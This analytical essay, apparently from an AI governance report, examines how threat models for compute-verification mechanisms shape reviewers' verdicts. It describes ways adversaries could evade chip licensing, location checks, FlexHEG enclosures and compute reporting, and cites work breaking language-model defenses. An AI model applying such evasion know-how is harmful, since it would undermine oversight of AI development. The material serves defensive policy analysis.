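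These defenses would stop a reseller with a laptop, but they depend on the chip's memory, which stores the regulator's public key, the chip's identity and the number of the last license. A laboratory that could reset the stored number could reuse an old license. It could also attack the meter or the circuit that slows the chip down. An assessment of offline licensing therefore has to state whether the owner can alter the chip's memory, which would not be clear from a list of the three simpler attacks.

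In the other idea, the *fixed set*, the manufacturer groups chips into pods. It allows fast data exchange within each pod but only a slow connection to the outside, which makes it difficult to train a large model across many pods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that a few compromised devices might act as bridges between pods, carrying the averaged results that a training run needs to share.

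Suppose an adversary wants to join 10,000 chips in pods of 128, and altering a device costs $40,000. Altering every chip would cost $400 million. If one altered device per pod could serve as a bridge to the other pods, the adversary would need only 79, for about $3.2 million. Nobody has shown that one device could carry enough data, so the lower figure is speculative, but it would change the conclusion about whether almost any adversary could afford the attack. The number of altered devices also affects how likely inspectors are to find one. If they examined 300 randomly chosen chips, they would find at least one of the 79 about 91% of the time, provided that the bridges are among the chips they sample from and that they recognize every alteration.

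### State-level resistance as a design goal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of the three FlexHEG reports, calls for enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". It also acknowledges that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and on how sophisticated the rules can be. A reviewer should therefore treat state-level resistance as a goal for the finished system, not a property of the first product.

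*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* divides its goal into 25 design requirements, some of which conflict. Besides resisting tampering, the system should be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, fit standard racks, work with existing cooling and rarely raise false alarms. The report suggests that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable ordinarily, 5% if regulations required the system, and 20% if political leaders strongly supported it. For a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $6,000 for protection.

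The date and the security requirement are the hardest to reconcile. Building the checking processor into the AI chip would give the best security. But the report estimates that chip designers would need one to four years to make this change, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the old chips would not be replaced until sometime between late 2028 and early 2033.

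Fitting the processor to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might be able to separate it more easily from the chip it monitors. New firmware would be faster still, but it would rely on the chip's existing protection. A government that insists on an early date is therefore choosing protection against only a weaker adversary, and it should state this in its verdict.

The threat appendix describes four situations instead of assuming one adversary throughout:

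- In domestic oversight, the adversary is a company that will cheat only if it expects to avoid detection. To limit the risk of whistleblowers, it would involve only a few trusted employees.
- In treaty verification, the adversary is a state that also wants to avoid detection, but it may use hundreds of specialists.
- In treaty enforcement, a state may break the treaty openly and put thousands of experts to work on defeating the devices.
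- When FlexHEGs protect a company's own models, the adversary is a thief, who may need to compromise only one device.

Judging by these staff numbers, the treaty verifier faces an adversary between RAND's OC4 and OC5 levels, and the treaty enforcer faces one larger than a single OC5 operation.

The hardware requirements also depend on whether a state cheats secretly or openly. Tamper evidence can deter a secret cheater, but once a state has announced its withdrawal from the treaty, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the state can defeat the controls. That is much harder, so a device that is adequate for verification may be useless for enforcement.

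The appendix also considers states that help design or manufacture the device that will later restrict them. Such a state could argue for an enclosure that is vulnerable to a particular laser attack. The report concedes that this may be very difficult to prevent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties justify every design choice to each other, or that each bloc of countries build its own security processor and the device lock itself if the two give different results. As an example, they say this duplication might double the overhead from 5% to 10%. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the two processors, though they might achieve this by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

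The source of the parts is especially important for buyers of early versions. Aarne and Petrie expect the first international standard to be a "better-than-nothing" one that uses existing technology, with the weaker threat models of commercial products. They also warn that competition pushes chip makers to cut security testing short. A first-generation FlexHEG made from such parts might deter a domestic company that could lose its license, but the reports give no reason to expect it to withstand attacks by states, which the full design is meant to resist.

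### What a rating in years leaves unsaid

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives many of its mechanisms a rough feasibility rating and a development time. A registry of who owns AI chips and where they are, for example, gets "High" and "<1 year". The introduction says that readers should imagine attempts at evasion by the strongest states, and gives OC5 on the scale devised by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND as an example. Someone who reads only the ratings would miss that they assume such an adversary.

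The OC5 label and the figures don't quite match. An OC5 operation costs up to $1 billion on RAND's scale, whereas the MIRI paper assumes states will spend potentially billions of dollars on defeating verification. The two are compatible because a state could run several OC5 operations, but a designer who tested a mechanism against one $1 billion operation would have tested it against less than the paper assumes.

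The paper also sets an unusually specific target. Verification and enforcement should raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take more than 25 years. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested made training take at most 3.3 times as long, which is far short of the target, so the verifier would have to rely on detecting the disguise or on adding other obstacles. If each obstacle tripled the time and their effects multiplied, five would be enough. The paper considers weaker measures useful too, especially in combination.

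For locating chips, the paper compares inspections with chips that report their own location. Inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Self-reporting chips would take at least two years. The signaling is technically straightforward, and much of the delay comes from protecting the chip's key against a state and testing that protection. The same mechanism might be ready sooner if the adversary were a reseller. Time estimates therefore depend on the adversary as much as dollar estimates do, and the paper calls for separate work on domestic rules and less capable adversaries.

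Checking what the chips compute is harder. A data center could keep a record of every job, and the verifier could rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The data center's owner would then argue that the unchecked time is too short for a forbidden run. The MIRI paper calls this argument "non-trivial" and cites then-unpublished work by Mauricio Baker and colleagues.

As in the earlier example of hidden capacity, suppose that 1% of the work in a data center with 10,000 chips goes unchecked. That leaves 72,000 unchecked chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run that needs 5 million chip-hours would take almost six years. But an owner with 100 such data centers could finish in about three weeks by combining their unchecked time. This is one reason for the paper's concern about distributed training, in which distant data centers work on the same model, and for its view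 that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

The paper also warns that AI companies may train models in one large data center because it saves money, which doesn't show that a state would have to do the same. A reviewer who reads that a forbidden run "requires" certain equipment should ask whether the run would be impossible without it or only more expensive.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates verification today and after five years of serious effort. The rating rises from "No" to "Yes" for rules on computing in data centers, from "No" to "Maybe" for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, and only from "Very limited" to "Limited" for rules on AI-enabled weapons. One of the report's schemes for data centers would combine special verification hardware with a separate data center that both sides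 have checked, where they could run computations without exposing secrets.

The Oxford group makes four pessimistic assumptions so that its verdicts will hold even in unfavorable conditions: training can spread across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. These assumptions make the verdicts more credible. But they describe the circumstances of verification and omit the money and laboratories that a cheating state would use against the verification hardware. A reviewer should ask for those details before relying on the "Yes" verdict.

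*Beyond Training* (2026), a newer survey, covers 20 mechanisms for governing how people run AI models after training. It finds that 15 of them could use commercial technology that is ready for large-scale deployment. But it rates each as deployable against the adversary it was built for, and warns that far fewer give good protection against highly capable companies that run models or people who modify models through further training.

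This improves on a readiness level alone, but the reader still has to compare the two adversaries. For example, a cloud company's billing records are good evidence against a customer who disputes an invoice, but poor evidence against the company if it wants to hide its own training run, because the company writes the records.

A verdict can also expire because the task becomes easier for the adversary, even if the adversary's budget and staff stay the same. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In the earlier inspection example, a forbidden run needed 10,000 of the owner's 100,000 chips, and inspectors had to examine 29. A year later, at the low estimate, an equally capable model might need only 3,333 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about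 89. At the high estimate, it might need only 167 chips, and they would have to examine about 1,800.

Barnett also points out that a mechanism can fail because states suspect that someone has subverted the monitoring, even if no one has. They may then demand full access to each other's work, or switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. Switching off the chips would end the economic benefits of running AI on them. A proposal between rival states should therefore explain how strong the protection is and how each side could convince itself that it works.

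### Rules that rely on self-reported computing

Some laws set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model and leave the developer to calculate it. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer has to notify the European Commission. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

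These rules imply an adversary without describing one. If the regulator has no measurements of its own, the rule works only when the developer wants to obey the law or at least fears the consequences of a false report. Such a developer, which is minimally adversarial in CNAS's terms, might interpret an ambiguous definition in its own favor but won't falsify its records.

A dishonest developer could evade the rule without a chip laboratory, by leaving part of the training out of the total or by dividing the work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists this kind of splitting among the attacks on computing reports, and suggests having the chips sign measurements of their activity. That would make reports harder to falsify, but the rule would then depend on how well the chips resist tampering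 by their owners.

A regulator can do a rough check without special chips. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and its account of interruptions covers 54 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is a plausible but assumed rate, the total would be

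16,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (54 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵.

A regulator who knew only how many chips were used and for how many days could conclude that such a run had probably crossed the EU threshold. A dishonest company could reply that it had used the chips to train this model for no more than 18 of the 54 days and to serve customers for the rest. The regulator would need job records, power data or a witness to test that claim.

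Large companies do sometimes cheat on this scale. The FlexHEG threat appendix gives the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Cheating takes fewer people when a company reports its own computing total, because it has no test to deceive and only has to write down a smaller number.

Self-reporting can still be a sensible first rule. It costs little, it gives honest companies a clear duty, and a company can be punished for a false report if an employee later reveals the truth. Ansari rates licensing that relies on companies' reports as currently deployable, which is fair for companies that want to comply. But the rating would mislead a treaty negotiator, because a state that trains a forbidden model in secret will also omit it from its report.

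### Why authors leave the adversary out

Some of the gaps are reasonable because many mechanisms are still at an early stage. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists seven places where the checking function might go, from existing trusted execution environments to a device outside the server. A detailed attack tree for each would take months, and the designers may discard most of the seven. But the adversary is the same whichever option they choose, so they can write the adversary statement before the design is ready.

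Authors may also have a policy audience in mind. The FlexHEG series directs technical readers to the second report and policymakers to the third, and its fullest threat analysis is in an appendix to the second. This division is reasonable for a long work, but policymakers will decide whether to rely on the mechanism, and the half-page adversary statement would fit in an executive summary.

Unsettled policy goals are a more serious obstacle, because an author can't name the adversary of a rule that doesn't exist yet. Participants in the 2024 workshop thought that researchers could not foresee every policy use of their mechanisms and should concentrate on giving governments options. Aarne and Petrie deliberately discuss how to build a trustworthy FlexHEG system before they discuss what it should achieve. The FlexHEG appendix, with its four situations, and the MIRI paper, with its three policy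 goals, get around this problem by describing what a few possible uses would involve, without claiming that governments should adopt any of them.

Secrecy affects the numbers most. Chip makers don't publish everything about how they protect keys, and intelligence agencies don't publish what they can extract. The MIRI paper says Nvidia's H100 has a private key that could sign location reports, but that it's unclear how well the chip protects that key. It concludes that existing chips are probably insecure against the strongest states, partly because they don't appear to have undergone extremely rigorous testing. Giving readers the reason along with the judgment is a good way to handle missing information.

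Many people who write governance papers also lack experience in attacking hardware. Collaborating with hardware-security researchers can help, and the 2024 workshop brought them together with people from policy to do so. But these researchers lack data, because results from smartcards and other small devices may not carry over to an AI chip, which draws hundreds of watts and combines several pieces of silicon in one package. For example, a protective enclosure that works for a smartcard might trap too much heat around an AI chip.

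Testing may require help from the companies that design the chips. The workshop participants suggest that researchers who can't get that help start with programmable chips instead. Until someone has done such tests, an author can put "unknown, no laboratory has tried" in the cost column of an attack list, so that funders know which experiment to pay for.

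## Whether explicit threat models change what reviewers accept

Writing an explicit threat model might change an AI governance proposal, for example by prompting the designers of a location check to add random demands for sample chips. Reading the threat model might change a reviewer's verdict, so that someone who would have rejected the check accepts it as a way to catch resellers. Reading it might also make verdicts more accurate, so that more of the accepted mechanisms hold up against real attackers. Each effect needs separate evidence. For example, a changed verdict isn't evidence of a more accurate one, because the reviewer may have been right the first time.

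The most closely related research comes from software security, and many of its participants were students. No participant in the experiments below judged an AI governance mechanism.

### Effects on the plans people write

*The Battle for New York* (2018) describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modeling in 2017 to 25 of the 67 staff of New York City Cyber Command, the agency that defends the city government's computers. None had applied a threat-modeling method before. After a one-hour class, each had an individual session to apply the method to their own job. They looked for the asset that everything else depended on, listed its weaknesses and what an attacker would need to exploit them, and wrote a defense plan.

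The 25 plans contained 147 measures. The staff judged that 33% were new to the agency, 31% improved on existing defenses and 36% were already in place. The agency put many of the new ones into practice, and Stevens and colleagues checked its records after 120 days. New sensors on 1,331 machines had detected 541 intrusion attempts. A second login step had kept attackers out of five privileged accounts. Outside researchers the agency had invited to test a web server had found three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

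This is good evidence that the plans changed what the agency did, but weaker evidence that the agency needed threat modeling to make those changes, because Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group. A second login step is standard advice, and a day spent with a checklist might have led to some of the same measures. The participants had also volunteered, so they may have been keener on the method than their colleagues.

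Two of the agency's leaders reviewed the plans. They judged 24 of the 25 at least somewhat likely to address the threats and 16 detailed enough to carry out immediately. They also spotted a fake entry that the researchers had added. But they saw only plans that staff had written with threat modeling, so nobody knows how many plans written without it they would have accepted.

The method also differs from an adversary statement because it gives every attacker the same motive, which is to exploit the defender's weaknesses, and has no field for a budget. Even so, one manager took from it a new test for proposed defenses: "If the adversary doesn't care, then it's all just fluff." A reviewer who applied that test would accept different proposals, although this is only one person's remark.

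Other studies have compared threat modeling methods with each other. *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) tested attack trees against misuse cases, which are short written accounts of how someone might abuse a system. The student participants did better with attack trees, according to a summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024). *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners, who also found more threats with attack trees, but Mbaka and Tuma note that this difference was not statistically significant.

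These two experiments support using attack trees to find threats, but they can't show what the participants would have found without any threat model. A longer list of threats also doesn't guarantee a better verdict. If a reviewer sees twenty attacks on a location check instead of ten, and the reseller can't afford any of the extra ten, the reviewer may reject a check that would have worked because of them.

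The order of the work may matter more for feasibility. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique that considers risk first with one that leaves it until last. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats, wrote detailed attack scenarios and discussed in detail whether the threats were feasible. The risk-last participants found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The techniques did not differ in how productively participants found high-priority threats. The study still gives governance authors some reason to write the adversary statement before they list attacks, since a discussion that starts with the adversary's means is more likely to reach the question of feasibility.

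### How much a threat model can miss

A reviewer who relies on a threat model is relying on its writers to have found the threats. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how many threats such writers miss. Over three years, 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a digital publishing system for newspapers. Two experts compared the reports from the first two years with a catalog of known threats, and one expert checked the third year's reports the same way.

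In the first two years, 81% of the threats that an average team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those it should have found. In the third year, with security controls added to the system, the figures were 76% and 31%. Among the ten teams of the first two years, the weakest found 8 correct threats and missed 52, while the strongest found 53 and missed 2. Teams that spent more time did not find noticeably more. The students rated the technique as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realize how many threats they had overlooked.

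Professional engineers might do better. Scandariato and colleagues had no group working without STRIDE, so the figures don't show whether STRIDE helped. They do show that a technique can produce a mostly correct list of threats that is far from complete. For a governance mechanism, omissions matter more than errors, because a reviewer can strike out a false threat, but a missing one makes the mechanism look stronger than it is.

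Suppose each team has a 36% chance of finding the cheapest attack on a location check. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one team finds it is 59% with two teams, 74% with three and 89% with five. The real gain would probably be smaller, because teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Someone who knows the chip trade would therefore be a more useful addition than a fifth team of chip engineers.

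### Judging threats with more or less material

Mbaka and Tuma came closer to measuring verdicts. In a pilot for a larger experiment, they gave 41 master's students descriptions of two software tasks and ten possible threats to each. Half of the threats were real, and the researchers had invented the rest. The students had to pick out the real ones. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups with different aids. Some got a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system, and some could ask a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's.

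| Material besides the description | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 71.5% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 62.5% |
| Chatbot | 9.4 | 4.7 | 73.5% |
| Diagram and chatbot | 8.1 | 7.4 | 53.5% |

The last column is calculated from the group averages. Students with both aids accepted an average of 15.5 of the 20 threats, compared with 10.5 for students with neither. But students with both aids were right only slightly more than half the time, while those with neither were right more than 70% of the time. With about ten students per group, some of these differences may be due to chance. The pilot still illustrates why an experimenter has to measure accuracy as well as acceptance.

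A larger experiment found that people can also misjudge what helps them. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students in two countries judged a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Students considered the data flow diagram more useful when they also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. But the data flow diagram, combined with the sequence diagram, had no significant effect on how well they told real threats from fabricated ones. Reviewers of governance proposals saying they found an adversary statement helpful is therefore weak evidence that it improved their judgment.

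Both experiments tested diagrams of the system, not descriptions of the attacker. A reviewer who gets little from a second diagram of how a location check works may still benefit from learning that the adversary has $100,000 and no chip laboratory. The experiments are a reason to test for that benefit rather than assume it.

### The precedent in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have already campaigned for explicit threat models in work on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered to make an AI model misjudge them, such as a photograph with slight changes to its pixels. By 2018 researchers had published many defenses, and others kept breaking them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partly,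 using only the abilities that each defense's designers had assumed an attacker would have.

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that many papers assumed an attacker who could change an image only imperceptibly, without explaining who would be limited in this way. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, then set out what authors should state, including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the defense. They also asked authors to test each defense with *adaptive attacks*, designed specifically to defeat it.

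In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks had become the standard way to evaluate a defense. But they also broke all thirteen published defenses they examined, even though the designers had tried to use adaptive attacks themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve newer defenses for language models and broke most of them with attack success rates above 90%, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

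These teams chose which defenses to attack, so their results don't measure the failure rate of the whole field. But they show that even after authors had begun to state adversaries and test defenses against them, conference reviewers kept accepting defenses that failed. Authors had an incentive to stop testing once their own attacks failed, and a reviewer with a few hours per paper could rarely invent a better attack.

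Stating the adversary made mistakes easier to prove. When Athalye and colleagues broke a defense under its designers' own stated assumptions, the designers couldn't reply that they had meant a weaker attacker. Nor could the designers of a location check if they had written "a reseller with $100,000 and six weeks". However, anyone with the code and a few graphics processors can attack a published image classifier, often within days, whereas testing a governance chip takes samples, laboratory equipment and perhaps the manufacturer's permission. Mistakes in governance threat models would therefore probably last longer, unless somebody pays for the tests before the chips go on sale.

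### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a useful policy case because people have argued publicly about its feasibility. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. Exporters would have to report evidence that a chip had been diverted or that somebody had tried to disable or spoof the check. The bill named some attacks but did not specify the attacker's budget, skill or time.

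A House committee voted on the bill in March 2026, but the bill was still pending late that year. The table lists the main arguments about chip tracking and the adversary that best fits each one. Most of these matches are inferences, because the speakers rarely specify an adversary.

| Argument | Who makes it | Adversary that fits the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks would expose diverted chips, and chip makers are able to provide them | Supporters of the bill, such as Congressman Bill Foster | Resellers and shell companies |
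| The requirements are potentially unworkable | Semiconductor Industry Association | Unclear; the argument is strongest if the check has to withstand a state |
| Back doors and remote off-switches would give attackers a way into everybody's chips | Nvidia, in a public statement of August 2025 | Hackers and hostile states attacking honest owners |
| Location features could serve as back doors for the United States | China's cybersecurity regulator | The US government and the manufacturer |

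A supporter thinking of resellers can point to firmware that times a chip's replies, which a manufacturer could plausibly deliver within 180 days. An engineer thinking of a state laboratory will answer that protecting the key properly requires new hardware, which takes much longer. If the bill specified the adversary, the industry association would have to say whether it considers the check unworkable even against a reseller, and the sponsors would have to admit that the check would not reliably stop a state-backed buyer.

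Nvidia is worried about attackers who misuse the control against a lawful owner, so evidence about smugglers doesn't answer its objection. Whether the objection applies depends on the design, because an intruder could do little with a feature that only signs timing challenges but much more with one that can also switch off the chip. Even if Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurance is right, the company could consistently believe that the check is possible but that mandating it is unwise.

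The committee's vote can't show whether an adversary statement would have changed anyone's mind, because the members did not vote on a version of the bill that contained one. An adversary statement might even have reduced support for the bill. Some members who voted for a measure against "China" might have been less enthusiastic about one against middlemen in Malaysia.

### Cost, sovereignty and industry interest

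A more skeptical view is that threat models do not decide what governments accept. Companies oppose rules that cost them sales, governments oppose foreign controls on their territory, and both then look for technical reasons. Nvidia's decision to make its location tool compulsory for some cloud providers fits this view fairly well. It came while the bill was pending and the company's chief executive was facing questions from lawmakers, and nobody had published a new threat model that would explain it. Political pressure is a simpler explanation, although Nvidia may have had undisclosed technical reasons.

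The direct cost of the check seems too small to explain much opposition. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the landmark servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year. Lost sales could matter more. At $30,000 per chip, a check that stopped the diversion of 10,000 chips a year would lose the manufacturer $300 million if no lawful buyer wanted them, but perhaps nothing if lawful buyers were waiting. The industry's resistance should then depend more on how scarce chips are than on how strong the location check is. Somebody could test this by comparing companies' positions over time.

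Sovereignty is harder to separate from threat modeling. Designers can address part of the Chinese regulator's concern about back doors technically, for example with firmware that the owner can inspect and that only signs timing challenges. They can't address the other part this way, because a government that rejects any foreign monitoring on principle will still reject it after they have closed every back door.

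Interests and explicit threat models can both affect what reviewers accept. A lobbyist who objects because of lost sales will often claim instead that the mechanism doesn't work. If that claim is false, an adversary statement makes it harder to sustain, because other engineers can check it. This doesn't help with a legislator who never read the technical argument. Explicit threat models are therefore more likely to influence a standards body or a licensing office than a vote in Congress.

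### An experiment with reviewers

An experiment on this question has to allow for the possibility that stating a threat model makes some reviewers more likely to accept a proposal and others less likely. A reviewer who rejects location checks because a laboratory can copy a key may accept them if the stated adversary is a reseller without a laboratory. Another reviewer may approve workload classification as ready for use, then withdraw that approval on learning that users will disguise their work. Ansari already rates the cases with and without disguise separately. Suppose half of all reviewers accept a location check when no adversary is named, 80% accept it against a reseller and 20% accept it against a state. An experimenter who pooled equal-sized reseller and state groups would find 50% acceptance, the same as without a statement, and might conclude that the statement had no effect.

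The following design avoids that problem and is small enough for a university or think tank to run. All reviewers read the same eight-page proposal for a location check. One group also gets a half-page statement describing the reseller, and another gets one describing the state-backed buyer. The control group gets half a page of more detail about the landmark servers, so that all groups read the same amount. A computer randomly assigns reviewers to groups, separately for engineers and policy analysts.

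Each reviewer first decides whether a licensing office should rely on the check as proposed, and explains why in two sentences. The experimenters then compare acceptance in each of the two statement groups with acceptance in the control group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 75%, they need about 70 reviewers per group, or 210 in all. At $100 an hour for two hours each, the reviewers would cost $42,000. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% would take about 470 per group, which is probably more qualified people than anyone could recruit.

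The reviewers don't all have to be security engineers. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) supports including people who work in policy, although finding a diagram usable is easier than judging whether an attack would work. Students could take part in a pilot, as they did for Mbaka and Tuma. Publishing the design and planned analysis before the main experiment, as Mbaka and Tuma also did, would make it harder for supporters of threat modeling to pick the most favorable result afterward.

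A change in acceptance would show that reviewers had read the statement, but perhaps little else, because "feasible against a reseller" is an easier standard than "feasible". The experimenters should therefore measure agreement too. Two randomly chosen members of a group will disagree about 50% of the time if half the group accepts the check, and 32% of the time if 80% accept it. If reviewers in each statement group agree more with one another than those in the control group do, that would support the idea that unstated adversaries cause some of the disagreement. The control group's written reasons would show which adversaries its members had pictured.

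Accuracy is the hardest to measure because nobody knows the true answer for a mechanism that does not exist yet. Software researchers have the same problem and have mostly compared threat models with expert opinion. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) instead uses programs with deliberately built-in weaknesses, so a researcher can count how many of those weaknesses appear in a threat model. The experimenters could take a similar approach by building a small working location check from ordinary computers and a few landmark servers. Before recruiting reviewers, they would hire one team to attack it with the reseller's resources and another to attack it with a scaled-down version of the state-backed buyer's resources.

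After giving their verdicts, all reviewers would get the same list of ten attacks and both adversary statements, and would predict which attacks each team had carried out. Some of the ten should be attacks that do not work. For example, replaying yesterday's answer to a landmark server sounds plausible but fails because each challenge is random. The statement groups would have had longer to think about one of the adversaries, so the experimenters could see whether the extra time made those groups' predictions about that adversary more accurate.

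The same experiment could test the skeptical view. Within each group, half the reviewers would read that the check costs $10 million a year, and the other half that it costs $200 million. If the price changed verdicts much more than the adversary statement did, cost would better explain the verdicts, at least for reviewers without a stake in the outcome. Recruiting some reviewers from chip companies and export-control agencies would show whether people with a stake respond differently, although there would probably be too few for a precise answer.

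A follow-up could test whether a well-written adversary statement makes reviewers overconfident. The experimenters would remove recruitment from the description of the state-backed buyer, ask a new group of reviewers to judge the check, and count how many noticed that the statement omitted the possibility of the buyer bribing the technician who runs the landmark servers.
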